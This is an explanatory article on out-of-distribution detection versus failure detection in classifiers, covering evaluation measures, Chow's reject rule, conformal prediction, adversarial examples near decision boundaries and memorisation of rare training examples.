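# Out-of-distribution detection and classifier errors on familiar inputs near decision boundaries

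## Two ways a classifier can fail

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the data the model learned from. Most research on it concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray. A classifier trained on labelled examples assigns one of its classes to every input, even an input that belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to catch such inputs. Classifiers also make errors on familiar kinds of input, either because the input contains too little information to determine its class or because the training data included few examples like it. Both kinds of failure can injure people when classifiers are used in medicine or driving, but an out-of-distribution detector may miss the second kind.

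A classifier with only two classes, cat and dog, is enough to set out both.

### From raw scores to a decision boundary

Suppose a developer trains a neural network on several thousand daylight photographs of cats and dogs. The network then works under what Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed-set assumption: the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist. For a new photograph it computes one raw score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

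p(cat) = e^(cat score) / (e^(cat score) + e^(dog score))

If the cat score is 3 and the dog score is 1, then e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ is about 2.7, so the probability of "cat" is 20.1/22.8, or 88%, and the probability of "dog" is 12%. The classifier's answer is the class with the larger probability, and its confidence is that probability, also called the maximum softmax probability.

With two classes, a softmax classifier's confidence depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives 50% confidence, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) blamed the fast-growing exponential in softmax for much of the overconfidence of neural networks. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

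A digital photograph is a list of pixel brightness values, so we can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per value. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the cat score equals the dog score. Confidence there is 50%, the lowest confidence a two-class softmax can produce.

The boundary a trained network uses, called the fitted boundary, may differ from the best boundary, which gives the lowest possible error. In a classifier that tells cats from dogs, the best boundary runs where a photograph is equally likely to show either animal. Training moves the fitted boundary towards the best one. How close it gets depends on how many training examples lie nearby and whether the network is flexible enough to match the best boundary's shape.

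### Familiar and unfamiliar, right and wrong

An in-distribution, or familiar, input comes from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source. The classifier can be right or wrong on either kind of input, which gives four cases.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A clear daylight photograph of a cat; answer "cat" | An ordinary-looking photograph of a cat; answer "dog" |
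| **Unfamiliar input** | A dark photograph of a cat; answer "cat" | An airplane; answer "cat" |

A classifier can label an ordinary-looking cat "dog" for two different reasons. One is that the input is ambiguous, meaning that more than one class is plausible given what the picture shows. For example, the cat may be lying half behind a sofa with only its furry back in view. Even the best decision boundary would misclassify some pictures like this. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that more training data of the same sort does not fix the problem, because the information needed to tell the classes apart is missing from the input.

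A classifier can also fail on a rare input, such as a clear photograph of a hairless cat whose breed appears only three times in the training set. A person would easily recognize the cat, but the network had almost no training examples to constrain its decision boundary in that region, so it may place the picture far on the dog side with high confidence. The rare input is still in-distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, noting that an outlier may come from a sparse part of the training distribution rather than from a different source.

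Unfamiliar inputs also come in two forms. Under covariate shift, the input looks different from the training data but still belongs to a known class, as with a dark photograph of a cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a larger-scale example, a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The classifier may still label such inputs correctly, but it may also label the cat "dog".

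Under new-class shift, the true class is not on the classifier's list. A cat-or-dog classifier can't label an airplane correctly, because its probabilities for "cat" and "dog" must add up to one, leaving none for "neither". Li, Lu and colleagues use this example to point out that if the airplane happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently take it for one of them. For instance, a network that relies on pointed ears might respond the same way to a tail fin.

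### Training distribution and model scope

The rows of the table depend on where the data came from and the columns on what a particular classifier does with them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the second idea a name. The scope of a model is the set of inputs on which its answer matches the truth. In their notation, with f for the model and Ω for an imaginary oracle that always returns the true class,

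D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

If the developer trains a second network with a different architecture on the same photographs, the training distribution stays the same, but the scope will probably change. The new network may classify the hairless cat correctly and misclassify a few of the dark photographs that the first network got right.

Scope and distribution can therefore differ in two ways, with different consequences. Rejecting the dark cat, which is in scope but outside the distribution, discards a correct answer and makes the system less useful. Accepting the cat labeled "dog", which is inside the distribution but out of scope, passes on an error. New-class shift is simpler because no input from a new class can be in scope.

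Scope is also easier to check, because anyone who knows a photograph's true class can see whether the classifier's answer matches it. There is no comparable test for "in-distribution", as Guérin and colleagues show with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cats and dogs. The network classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly. When they brightened the same images, accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4.

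No step in that series marks where the images become unfamiliar. Drawing the line before factor 2 discards about four right answers for every wrong one, but drawing it after factor 2 accepts images with three times the original error rate. Even at factor 4, the network's accuracy is far above the 10% expected from guessing. It still recognises one of the cats that Guérin and colleagues display, yet it gets an unaltered frog wrong. Some of the brightest pictures are so washed out that a viewer might doubt whether "dog" is still the right label, which makes the distinction between covariate shift and new-class shift unclear as well.

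Guérin and colleagues consider one repair, which is to call a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it drops below a threshold the user picks. The factor-2 images narrowly count as familiar at a threshold of 80%, but not at 90%. But this definition applies only to whole sets, not to single photographs. It also depends on the model, so it is already close to a definition based on the model's scope.

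Other authors draw the line by convention, and their conventions differ. *COOkeD* (2025) treats inputs under covariate shift as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. Valdenegro-Toro counts cats and dogs of breeds missing from the training set as OOD. By that rule, the same photograph of the hairless cat is rare if the training set has three examples of the breed and OOD if it has none. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls the term a misnomer for many applications, because it is often unclear which distribution to check an input against.

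### Another source, or a wrong answer?

OOD detection is meant to identify inputs that come from a different source than the training data, while failure detection is meant to identify wrong answers. The two are easy to confuse. Hendrycks and Gimpel considered both in 2016 and used the same score, confidence, for each.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two labels for each test input. The outlier label records whether the input comes from outside the training distribution, and the failure label records whether the classifier got it wrong. Both labels are negative for the clear cat and positive for the airplane, so a test made up only of clear cats and airplanes cannot show whether a detector is finding outliers or failures. The labels differ for the other two photographs. A perfect OOD detector accepts the cat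 that the classifier calls a dog and rejects the dark cat that it correctly calls a cat. Both decisions are wrong for a user who wants correct answers.

Researchers test many detectors against the outlier label, which Guérin and colleagues see as a stand-in for the failure label because networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. This holds on average in the brightness series. Jaeger and colleagues complain that OOD detection researchers commonly state the goal of catching a classifier's failures but then measure something else, using a protocol that rewards a score for accepting misclassified familiar inputs. Both groups want detectors evaluated against the failure label whenever there is a classifier. That seems right for a runtime monitor, which checks each input or answer during operation and can block it.

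Asking about the source is still useful because the remedies differ. A second photograph from a better angle may resolve the cat behind the sofa but will not help with the airplane. Hendrickx and colleagues accordingly distinguish two reasons for a classifier to use a reject option, a rule that lets it decline to answer. Novelty rejection applies when the input is far from the training data. Ambiguity rejection applies when several classes are plausible, and they also use the term for regions where the model fits badly.

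Some systems check for both kinds of failure. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give every input two scores, one for whether it is in-distribution and one for whether the label can be trusted, and accept an answer only if both scores clear their thresholds. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for a brain-recording classifier whose accuracy dropped almost to chance on OOD data. Either check can send the case to a human expert.

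### Four measures on ten photographs

The choice of question also changes the numbers that researchers report. Take ten invented photographs, in order of the cat-or-dog classifier's confidence.

| Confidence | Photograph | Answer | Source | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Clear cat | cat | in-distribution | yes |
| 0.98 | Clear dog | dog | in-distribution | yes |
| 0.97 | Airplane | cat | OOD, new class | no |
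| 0.95 | Clear cat | cat | in-distribution | yes |
| 0.91 | Hairless cat | dog | in-distribution, rare | no |
| 0.88 | Dark photograph of a cat | cat | OOD, covariate | yes |
| 0.80 | Dog in profile | dog | in-distribution | yes |
| 0.70 | Dark photograph of a dog | cat | OOD, covariate | no |
| 0.60 | Fox | dog | OOD, new class | no |
| 0.55 | Cat half behind a sofa | dog | in-distribution, ambiguous | no |

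**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For OOD detection, the groups are the six in-distribution photographs and the four OOD ones. The in-distribution photograph has the higher confidence in 16 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 16/24, or 0.67. Failure detection uses the same classifier and confidences, but the groups are the five right answers and the five wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80.

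AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 0.2 from every confidence in the table would leave both results unchanged. Badly exaggerated confidences can therefore still work reasonably well for detection. The digit network that gave random noise an average confidence of 91% reached an AUROC of 0.90 at telling noise from digits, because real digits tended to score even higher. A detector with a high AUROC can still make serious errors on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and obtained an AUROC of 0.97 when it was shown pictures of clothing, yet some of the clothing received very low uncertainty and some malformed digits received high uncertainty.

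**FPR@95** is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only six in-distribution photographs, the detector must accept all six to reach 95%, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.55, the score of the cat behind the sofa. That threshold also accepts all four OOD photographs, so FPR@95 is 100%. Without the cat behind the sofa, the threshold could rise to 0.80 and the detector would accept only two OOD photographs, the airplane and the dark cat, so this one ambiguous familiar input doubles FPR@95 from 50% to 100%. In a test set of thousands, a few such inputs would fit within the 5% that the detector can reject, but a large population of them would not.

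Readers comparing figures across papers should check how each paper defines the measure. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that some authors instead fix the share of OOD inputs caught at 95% and report how many in-distribution inputs the detector flags by mistake, often without stating which version they use. On the ten photographs, that version gives 67%, because the detector wrongly flags four of the six in-distribution ones.

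**Coverage** is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. If it declines whenever its confidence is below 0.85, it answers six out of ten photographs, so coverage is 60%. Two of those six answers are wrong, the airplane and the hairless cat, so the error rate among answered inputs, called selective risk, is 33%. At full coverage, it is 50%. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate and never increases the number of answers.

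**AURC** (area under the risk-coverage curve) averages that error rate over all coverages, so no threshold has to be chosen. For a finite list, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the error rate on the single most confident answer, then on the top two, the top three and so on, and averages these rates. For the ten photographs the rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5, 2/6, 2/7, 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10, which average 0.29. Lower is better. If the same classifier ranked all five right answers first, its AURC would be 0.18, and not zero, because it would still make five errors. AURC therefore reflects accuracy as well as ranking, which is why Jaeger and colleagues recommend it as the main measure of failure detection.

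An error's contribution depends heavily on its rank. The airplane, in third place, counts toward eight of the ten error rates and contributes 0.14 of the 0.29. The cat behind the sofa counts toward only the last and contributes 0.01. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, think this gives confident errors too much weight and propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number answered. On five of the six data sets they examined, this substantially changed how the methods ranked.

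## Theory: why familiar inputs near a boundary are misclassified

A classifier can misclassify a familiar input for three reasons. The classes may overlap, so some inputs fit more than one. Training may have put the fitted boundary in the wrong place. Or, in a space with thousands of dimensions, the fitted boundary may pass very close to an input that plainly belongs to one class. The cause matters because the classifier's confidence is a much better guide to overlap than to errors that arise from high dimensionality.

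### Overlapping classes

Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier sees only one number for each animal, its snout length x, on a scale where the average cat scores −1 and the average dog +1. Each class follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, and cats and dogs are equally common. The odds of "dog" against "cat" at a given x are the ratio of the heights of the two curves:

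e^(−(x − 1)²/2) / e^(−(x + 1)²/2) = e^(2x)

The probability of "dog" is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). This is the softmax formula again, with a gap of 2x between the scores.

The best boundary lies at x = 0, where the two classes are equally probable. A dog falls on the wrong side if its snout is more than one standard deviation shorter than the average dog's, which happens 15.9% of the time. Cats are misclassified at the same rate, when their snouts are more than one standard deviation longer than the average cat's. No classifier that uses only x can have a lower error rate. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) gives the general form, in which the lowest possible chance of error at any input is one minus the probability of its most likely class, and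 the Bayes error is the average of that quantity over all inputs.

| Snout length x | Density of inputs | Lowest possible chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 50% |
| −1 or +1 | 0.226 | 12% |
| −2 or +2 | 0.123 | 1.8% |
| −3 or +3 | 0.027 | 0.2% |

The density column shows how common each snout length is across cats and dogs together. It peaks at the boundary, so the most ambiguous animal is also the most familiar one. A detector that flags unusual inputs will therefore miss the animals most likely to be misclassified. If it rejects the rarest 5% of animals, those with x below about −2.6 or above 2.6, it removes animals that the classifier labels correctly more than 99% of the time. The error rate rises from 15.9% for all animals to 16.7% for those that remain.

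The peak at the boundary depends on how far apart the classes are. Two equally common normal classes merge into a single hump when their means are at most two standard deviations apart, as they are here. With means at −2 and +2, there is a valley between them, and the density at the boundary drops to about a quarter of its value at the means. A detector that rejects the rarest 5% of inputs still narrowly accepts the boundary point, because inputs in the outer tails are rarer. With means at −3 and +3, the boundary is rare enough to reject, but the Bayes error is then only 0.1%, so the detector has few errors to catch.

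### Chow's rule for declining to answer

No choice between "cat" and "dog" removes the Bayes error, so a classifier given the same input can avoid it only by declining some cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most work on this idea to C. K. Chow, who published a rule for character-reading machines in 1957 and analysed its trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

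The rule follows from a comparison of costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a refusal c. If the likeliest class has probability p, answering with it costs 1 − p on average. Declining is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, so the classifier should decline whenever

p < 1 − c.

If a refusal is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.9. In the snout example, the classifier then refuses to label any animal with x between −1.10 and +1.10. This excludes 52% of all animals, and the error rate among the rest is 3.7%.

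| Threshold on p | Animals declined | Error among those answered | Average cost if a refusal costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (never declines) | 0% | 15.9% | 0.159 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 6.8% | 0.079 |
| 0.9 | 52% | 3.7% | 0.070 |
| 0.95 | 67% | 2.1% | 0.074 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.5% | 0.091 |

The cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.9, which matches the derivation. Because the classes overlap so much, lowering the error rate means declining many animals that the classifier would have labeled correctly. About 73% of the animals declined at 0.9 fall into this group, and reducing the error rate to 0.5% requires declining nine animals in ten.

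Boatas and colleagues applied Chow's rule to sensor readings from car catalytic converters, which their system had to classify as fresh or worn out. They set the refusal cost at 0.3, so the system named a class only if its probability exceeded 0.7. With two classes, a refusal cost above 0.5 would have disabled the reject option, because the more probable class always has a probability of at least 0.5. They added a separate threshold on the density of the readings to reject unfamiliar inputs, which the rule does not detect.

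*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the probability falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But the rule uses the true probability, and a trained network only estimates it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing these probabilities exactly is impossible in practice.

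### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the true label with probability 1 − ε, where the user picks ε, and it does not require the true probabilities. It uses a score for how strange an example looks with a given label. For a new input, the method tries each label in turn and computes the share of examples, counting the new one, that are at least as strange. If this share exceeds ε, the label goes into the set. The guarantee holds however good or bad the underlying classifier is, but a poor classifier produces less informative sets.

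With two classes, a set can hold one label, both or neither. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn this into a reject option by accepting only the single-label sets, and they work out the error rate among those. A set with both labels always contains the truth, and an empty set never does. All the errors that ε allows must therefore come from empty sets and single-label sets, which gives

error rate among accepted answers = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

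We can check this on the snout example. Let the strangeness of a label be one minus its true probability, and assume unlimited data. At ε = 1.8%, the prediction set contains both labels exactly where Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 declines. No sets are empty and 48% have a single label, so the error rate among accepted answers is 1.8/48, or 3.7%, as before. This is about twice ε, so a user who took ε for the error rate of the answers would underestimate it by about half.

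The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples, old and new, is equally probable. This is true of independent draws from a single source but not of a stream of inputs that switches from daylight photographs to night ones, so the guarantee covers only familiar inputs. It also holds only on average. In the snout example, an animal just outside the declined band still has a 10% chance of a wrong answer.

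The exact version of the guarantee also requires someone to reveal the true label after each prediction, which would usually make the prediction pointless. If a developer calibrates the method just once, the guarantee holds only with high probability and needs a safety margin. By the paper's formula, a developer with 500 calibration examples has to set ε to 4.5% to be 95% sure that the overall error is at most 10%. The method also doesn't guarantee frequent answers. On one small data set, a nearest-neighbour version gave single-label sets for at most about 40% of inputs, whatever ε the user chose, and declined to answer for the rest.

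Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues read a two-label set as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection. This makes sense when strangeness is measured by their nearest-neighbour score, the distance to the closest example with the same label, because an input far from all examples is then strange under both labels. It fails with the probability-based score. At ε = 20%, the empty sets in the snout example fall between x = −0.16 and +0.16, where animals are most common, while an implausible snout length of 10 gets the single label "dog".

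### A misplaced fitted boundary

So far the boundary has been in the best place. Now suppose that training on a small sample left it at x = 0.5, so the classifier calls every animal with a shorter snout a cat. It misclassifies 30.9% of dogs and 6.7% of cats, and the overall error rate rises to 18.8%. Of this, 15.9 percentage points come from the overlap between cats and dogs, and 2.9 come from the misplaced boundary.

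All of the extra error comes from the strip between 0 and 0.5, which contains 12% of the animals. The best boundary would misclassify 38% of the animals in that strip, and the fitted boundary misclassifies 62%.

A misplaced boundary also makes the reject option less effective. If the network's probabilities have shifted along with its boundary, then with the threshold of 0.9 it declines to classify animals between −0.60 and +1.60. It still declines about 50% of animals, but the error rate among the rest rises from 3.7% to 6.0%. At x = −0.6 the network reports 90% confidence in "cat" when the true probability is 77%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the snout example, requiring 96% confidence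 for "cat" and only 77% for "dog" fully restores the original band. But to find those two thresholds, a developer needs enough labelled examples to locate the correct boundary, and those examples could have been used for training.

More data of the same kind can remove the 2.9 points but not the 15.9. Even the 2.9 points may remain if the model is too simple. Hendrickx and colleagues give the example of a classifier that can only draw straight boundaries when the best boundary is curved. It will misclassify some region no matter how many examples it is trained on. A more flexible model solves this but needs more data to fit well.

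Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, show how much data a network can need to classify accurately. They trained networks to tell from a 60-by-60-pixel image whether a curve crosses itself. A program drew the curves and computed each label from the curve's coordinates, so there were no labelling mistakes. The network's accuracy was 89.35% with about 33,000 training images, 97.95% with about 2 million, and 98.75% with 66 million.

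As expected, most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary between the classes. Kindermans and Staats could estimate each image's distance from this boundary because the program can also change a curve gradually and recompute its label. About 6% of all test images were within the smallest distance they measured, but 53% of the misclassified ones were. The error rate was therefore about 11% near the boundary and 0.6% elsewhere. Many of the misclassified curves have a crossing that is also hard for a person to spot. Few developers can generate 66 million perfectly labelled examples, so in most applications a larger share of the errors probably occurs because the fitted boundary is far from the true one.

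Errors caused by overlap need a different remedy, which is to give the classifier more informative inputs. Suppose it also measures ear shape, which separates cats from dogs as well as snout length does, and that the two measurements are unrelated among animals of one species. Adding the two measurements together doubles the distance between the class means but multiplies the standard deviation only by the square root of 2, because random deviations partly cancel. The Bayes error falls from 15.9% to 7.9%, and with four such measurements it would be 2.3%. Measuring the same snout twice would not reduce the error if the ruler were perfectly accurate, because the second measurement would add no information.

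### Closeness in many dimensions

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 measurements. Having so many can nearly eliminate the overlap between cats and dogs, but it also creates far more directions in which the fitted boundary can lie close to an input.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, sometimes invisibly, to change the classifier's answer. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that these errors are about as close to the original images as we should expect, given how often the same networks misclassify images with random noise.

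Their argument begins with a flat boundary. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Suppose the network gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part has standard deviation σ however many dimensions there are. So the distance d from the clean image to the boundary is

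d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% this point is −2.33, so noise of 0.1 per value puts the boundary 0.23 away.

The total distance the noise moves the image grows with the number of dimensions, n. By Pythagoras's theorem, n independent steps of typical size σ, one in each dimension, add up to about σ√n.

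| Number of values in the input | Distance the noise moves it | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 (a larger photograph) | 39 | 0.23 |

In the large photograph, random noise moves the image 167 times the distance to the boundary but crosses it only once in a hundred tries, because nearly all of the movement is parallel to the boundary. An attacker who knows the right direction can reach the boundary with a step of 0.23. Spread evenly over the photograph, that step changes each value by 0.0006, less than a sixth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

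Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For most test images, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as the formula predicts, but for a single image it can be much closer. When they added noise to a panda photograph, 0.1% of the noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the poodle region is 0.246 away, and they found it at 0.189. They also found an error at only 0.024, where the image was classified as "indri", a kind of lemur.

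They also use a theorem that assumes nothing about the boundary's shape. If a network misclassifies a share μ of noisy images, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy images lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error. A flat boundary is therefore the best case, and the five networks they tested were already close to it. The theorem applies to noisy images, not the clean ones they came from, so it does not by itself prove that a clean photograph has an error nearby.

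Pushing the boundary away requires very low error in noise, which is hard to achieve. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images until it classified 99.9% of them correctly, but its accuracy on new images with noise of 0.15 was 77.5%. Training on adversarial examples, the best-known defence, pushed the boundary back on average but reduced accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

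### Whether the altered image is still familiar

The tiny alteration that produces an adversarial example may turn a familiar photograph into an unfamiliar input, like an airplane shown to a cat-or-dog classifier, or it may leave the photograph familiar but on the wrong side of a misplaced decision boundary. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) found both kinds of adversarial example in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*.

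In "Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization", Stutz, Hein and Schiele treat the images a data source can produce as a data manifold, a thin, curved sheet within the space of all possible images. To know exactly where the manifold lies, they generated their own data, the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, stretched and rotated at random. When an attack could change pixels freely, the altered letters left the manifold almost at a right angle, and the closest image the generator could have produced was nearly always the original letter. The altered letters are therefore out-of-distribution in the strict sense, although they look unchanged to a person.

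Stutz and colleagues then restricted the attack to the generator's settings, such as the letter's rotation or position, so that the source could have produced every altered image. They also required the original class to remain the most probable. In the snout example, where the fitted boundary is at 0.5, such an attack could move a dog from 0.6 to 0.4, which changes the classifier's answer to "cat" while "dog" is still the better answer. Moving the dog to −0.1 would not count, since "cat" would then be right. An adversarial example on the manifold therefore lies between the fitted boundary and the best one.

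Adversarial examples on the manifold were harder to find than unrestricted ones. As Stutz and colleagues raised the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the success of the on-manifold attack fell along with the ordinary test error, while the unrestricted attack's success hardly changed. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially the same as ordinary accuracy, and that robustness off the manifold is largely independent of it.

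This is compatible with the argument from noise because the two papers measure different errors. Ford and colleagues tie adversarial examples to errors on noisy images, which also lie off the manifold. A network can become very accurate on clean letters without improving on noisy ones.

Kindermans and Staats tested both accounts on their curves. They object that Stutz and colleagues assumed a separate manifold for each class, which leaves no place where classes meet and so no way to tell hard images from easy ones. On the curves, an attack that stayed on the manifold reduced accuracy from 98.75% to no lower than 94.8%, and the images it succeeded on tended to be close to the true boundary. An attack that changed the pixels too slightly to notice easily reduced accuracy to 12.86%. It succeeded almost anywhere, including on curves with a large and obvious crossing.

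Kindermans and Staats then trained the network on images with added noise, which made slightly altered images part of the familiar data. Under the same pixel attack, accuracy was 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly hard cases near the true boundary. This supports the view that ordinary adversarial examples are a failure on unfamiliar inputs. However, this training worked far better than it had on photographs, and it was less effective on larger images. When they doubled the width and height of the images and the size of the attack, accuracy fell to 88.52%.

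### Is the closeness inevitable?

Some theorists have argued that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples in high dimensions. One theorem assumes that each class is spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images. In high dimensions, nearly all the points in any region that fills less than half of this space are close to the region's edge, so a small change is enough to move almost every image in the region into another class.

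Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked this assumption on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures. Each class occupied a tiny part of the space, and its share shrank at least exponentially as resolution increased. Putting their measurements into the theorem gives a minimum probability below zero, so the theorem predicts nothing about these images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. It adds that a robust classifier may exist that the available training algorithms cannot find.

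Attacks nevertheless needed less visible changes at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For one of the most robust networks, trained on pictures of seeds with adversarial examples included, the average squared change per pixel value that sufficed to fool it on 90% of images fell from 0.000242 at the smallest size to 0.0000432 at the largest. The larger pictures have 39 times as many values, so the total distance to the boundary grew, from about 1.7 to 4.6, but more slowly than the size of the picture. The researchers consider it an open question whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

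Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute these errors to what the networks learn. They collected images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and measured in how many independent directions those images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image, so each photograph of a dog is near images that the network confidently classifies as "cat". Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had confident regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust had about 250. Their explanation predicts this correlation, but other features of robust training could also produce it.

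Chow's rule offers little help with such an image. It rejects the image of the cat behind the sofa because a good classifier's confidence falls where the classes actually overlap. But an altered photograph of a dog can lie well inside a region where the network assigns 90% confidence to "cat", and a reject option with a 90% threshold would accept that answer.

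## Theory and measurement: rare cases inside the training distribution

An unaltered photograph, such as the one of the hairless cat, can also lie well inside the wrong class's region if the training set contains few similar photographs.

### How a small subgroup disappears in the average

Suppose that 1% of the photographs a classifier receives belong to a subgroup on which it errs 30% of the time, and that it errs on 1% of everything else. Its total error rate is

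0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.29%,

so its accuracy is 98.7%. The subgroup supplies 0.30 of those 1.29 percentage points, or 23% of all errors. Yet removing it from the test set would raise accuracy only to 99.0%. A test set of 1,000 photographs contains about ten members of the subgroup, and in roughly 15% of such test sets the classifier would make at most one error on those ten.

An OOD detector may or may not help, depending on which familiar inputs it rejects. A detector whose threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs could reject the entire subgroup. The error rate among accepted inputs would fall to 1.0%, but no input in the subgroup would get an answer, including the 70% that the classifier would have labeled correctly. The detector could also accept the entire subgroup and reject blurred photographs of ordinary cats instead. FPR@95 can be the same in both cases because it does not depend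 on which familiar inputs the detector rejects. This difference matters a great deal for patients with an unusual form of a disease, which a medical test set may hide under a broader label.

### Why a learner has to fit examples it has seen once

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as cats of different breeds in different poses. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Feldman assumes that a learner may be unable to predict a subpopulation's label before seeing at least one example from that subpopulation. A training set drawn from a long-tailed distribution will include many subpopulations with exactly one example.

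Whether such an example is worth fitting depends on how common its subpopulation is. Let n be the number of training examples. If the subpopulation's frequency is around 1/n, another member is likely to turn up among the next n inputs, and a learner that fitted the example will probably get it right. If the frequency is far lower, the example is an outlier and fitting it gains almost nothing. The learner can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so it has to fit outliers too or miss the gain from fitting the useful examples.

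Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so. The learner's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ₁ for each once-seen example that it fails to fit, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. This ratio is the average frequency of the subpopulations that have exactly one example in the training set.

For example, he draws n = 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. These subpopulations have an average frequency of 0.47/n, or one input in 106,000, which is about five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the examples seen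 only once has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. If a photograph is the only one of its kind in the training set, the learner should fit its label as long as that label is more likely than any other to be correct. In a common subpopulation, the neighbouring examples show that the label is wrong, and fitting it can reduce accuracy.

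*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) gives a more extreme example. Half of all inputs come from subpopulations that each have a frequency of about 1/(2n), and the other half come from subpopulations so rare that the learner could safely ignore them. About 61% of the training examples from the more common half are the only ones from their subpopulation, and so are nearly all of those from the rarer half. Only about 38% of these single examples are therefore worth fitting, and the learner cannot distinguish them from the rest.

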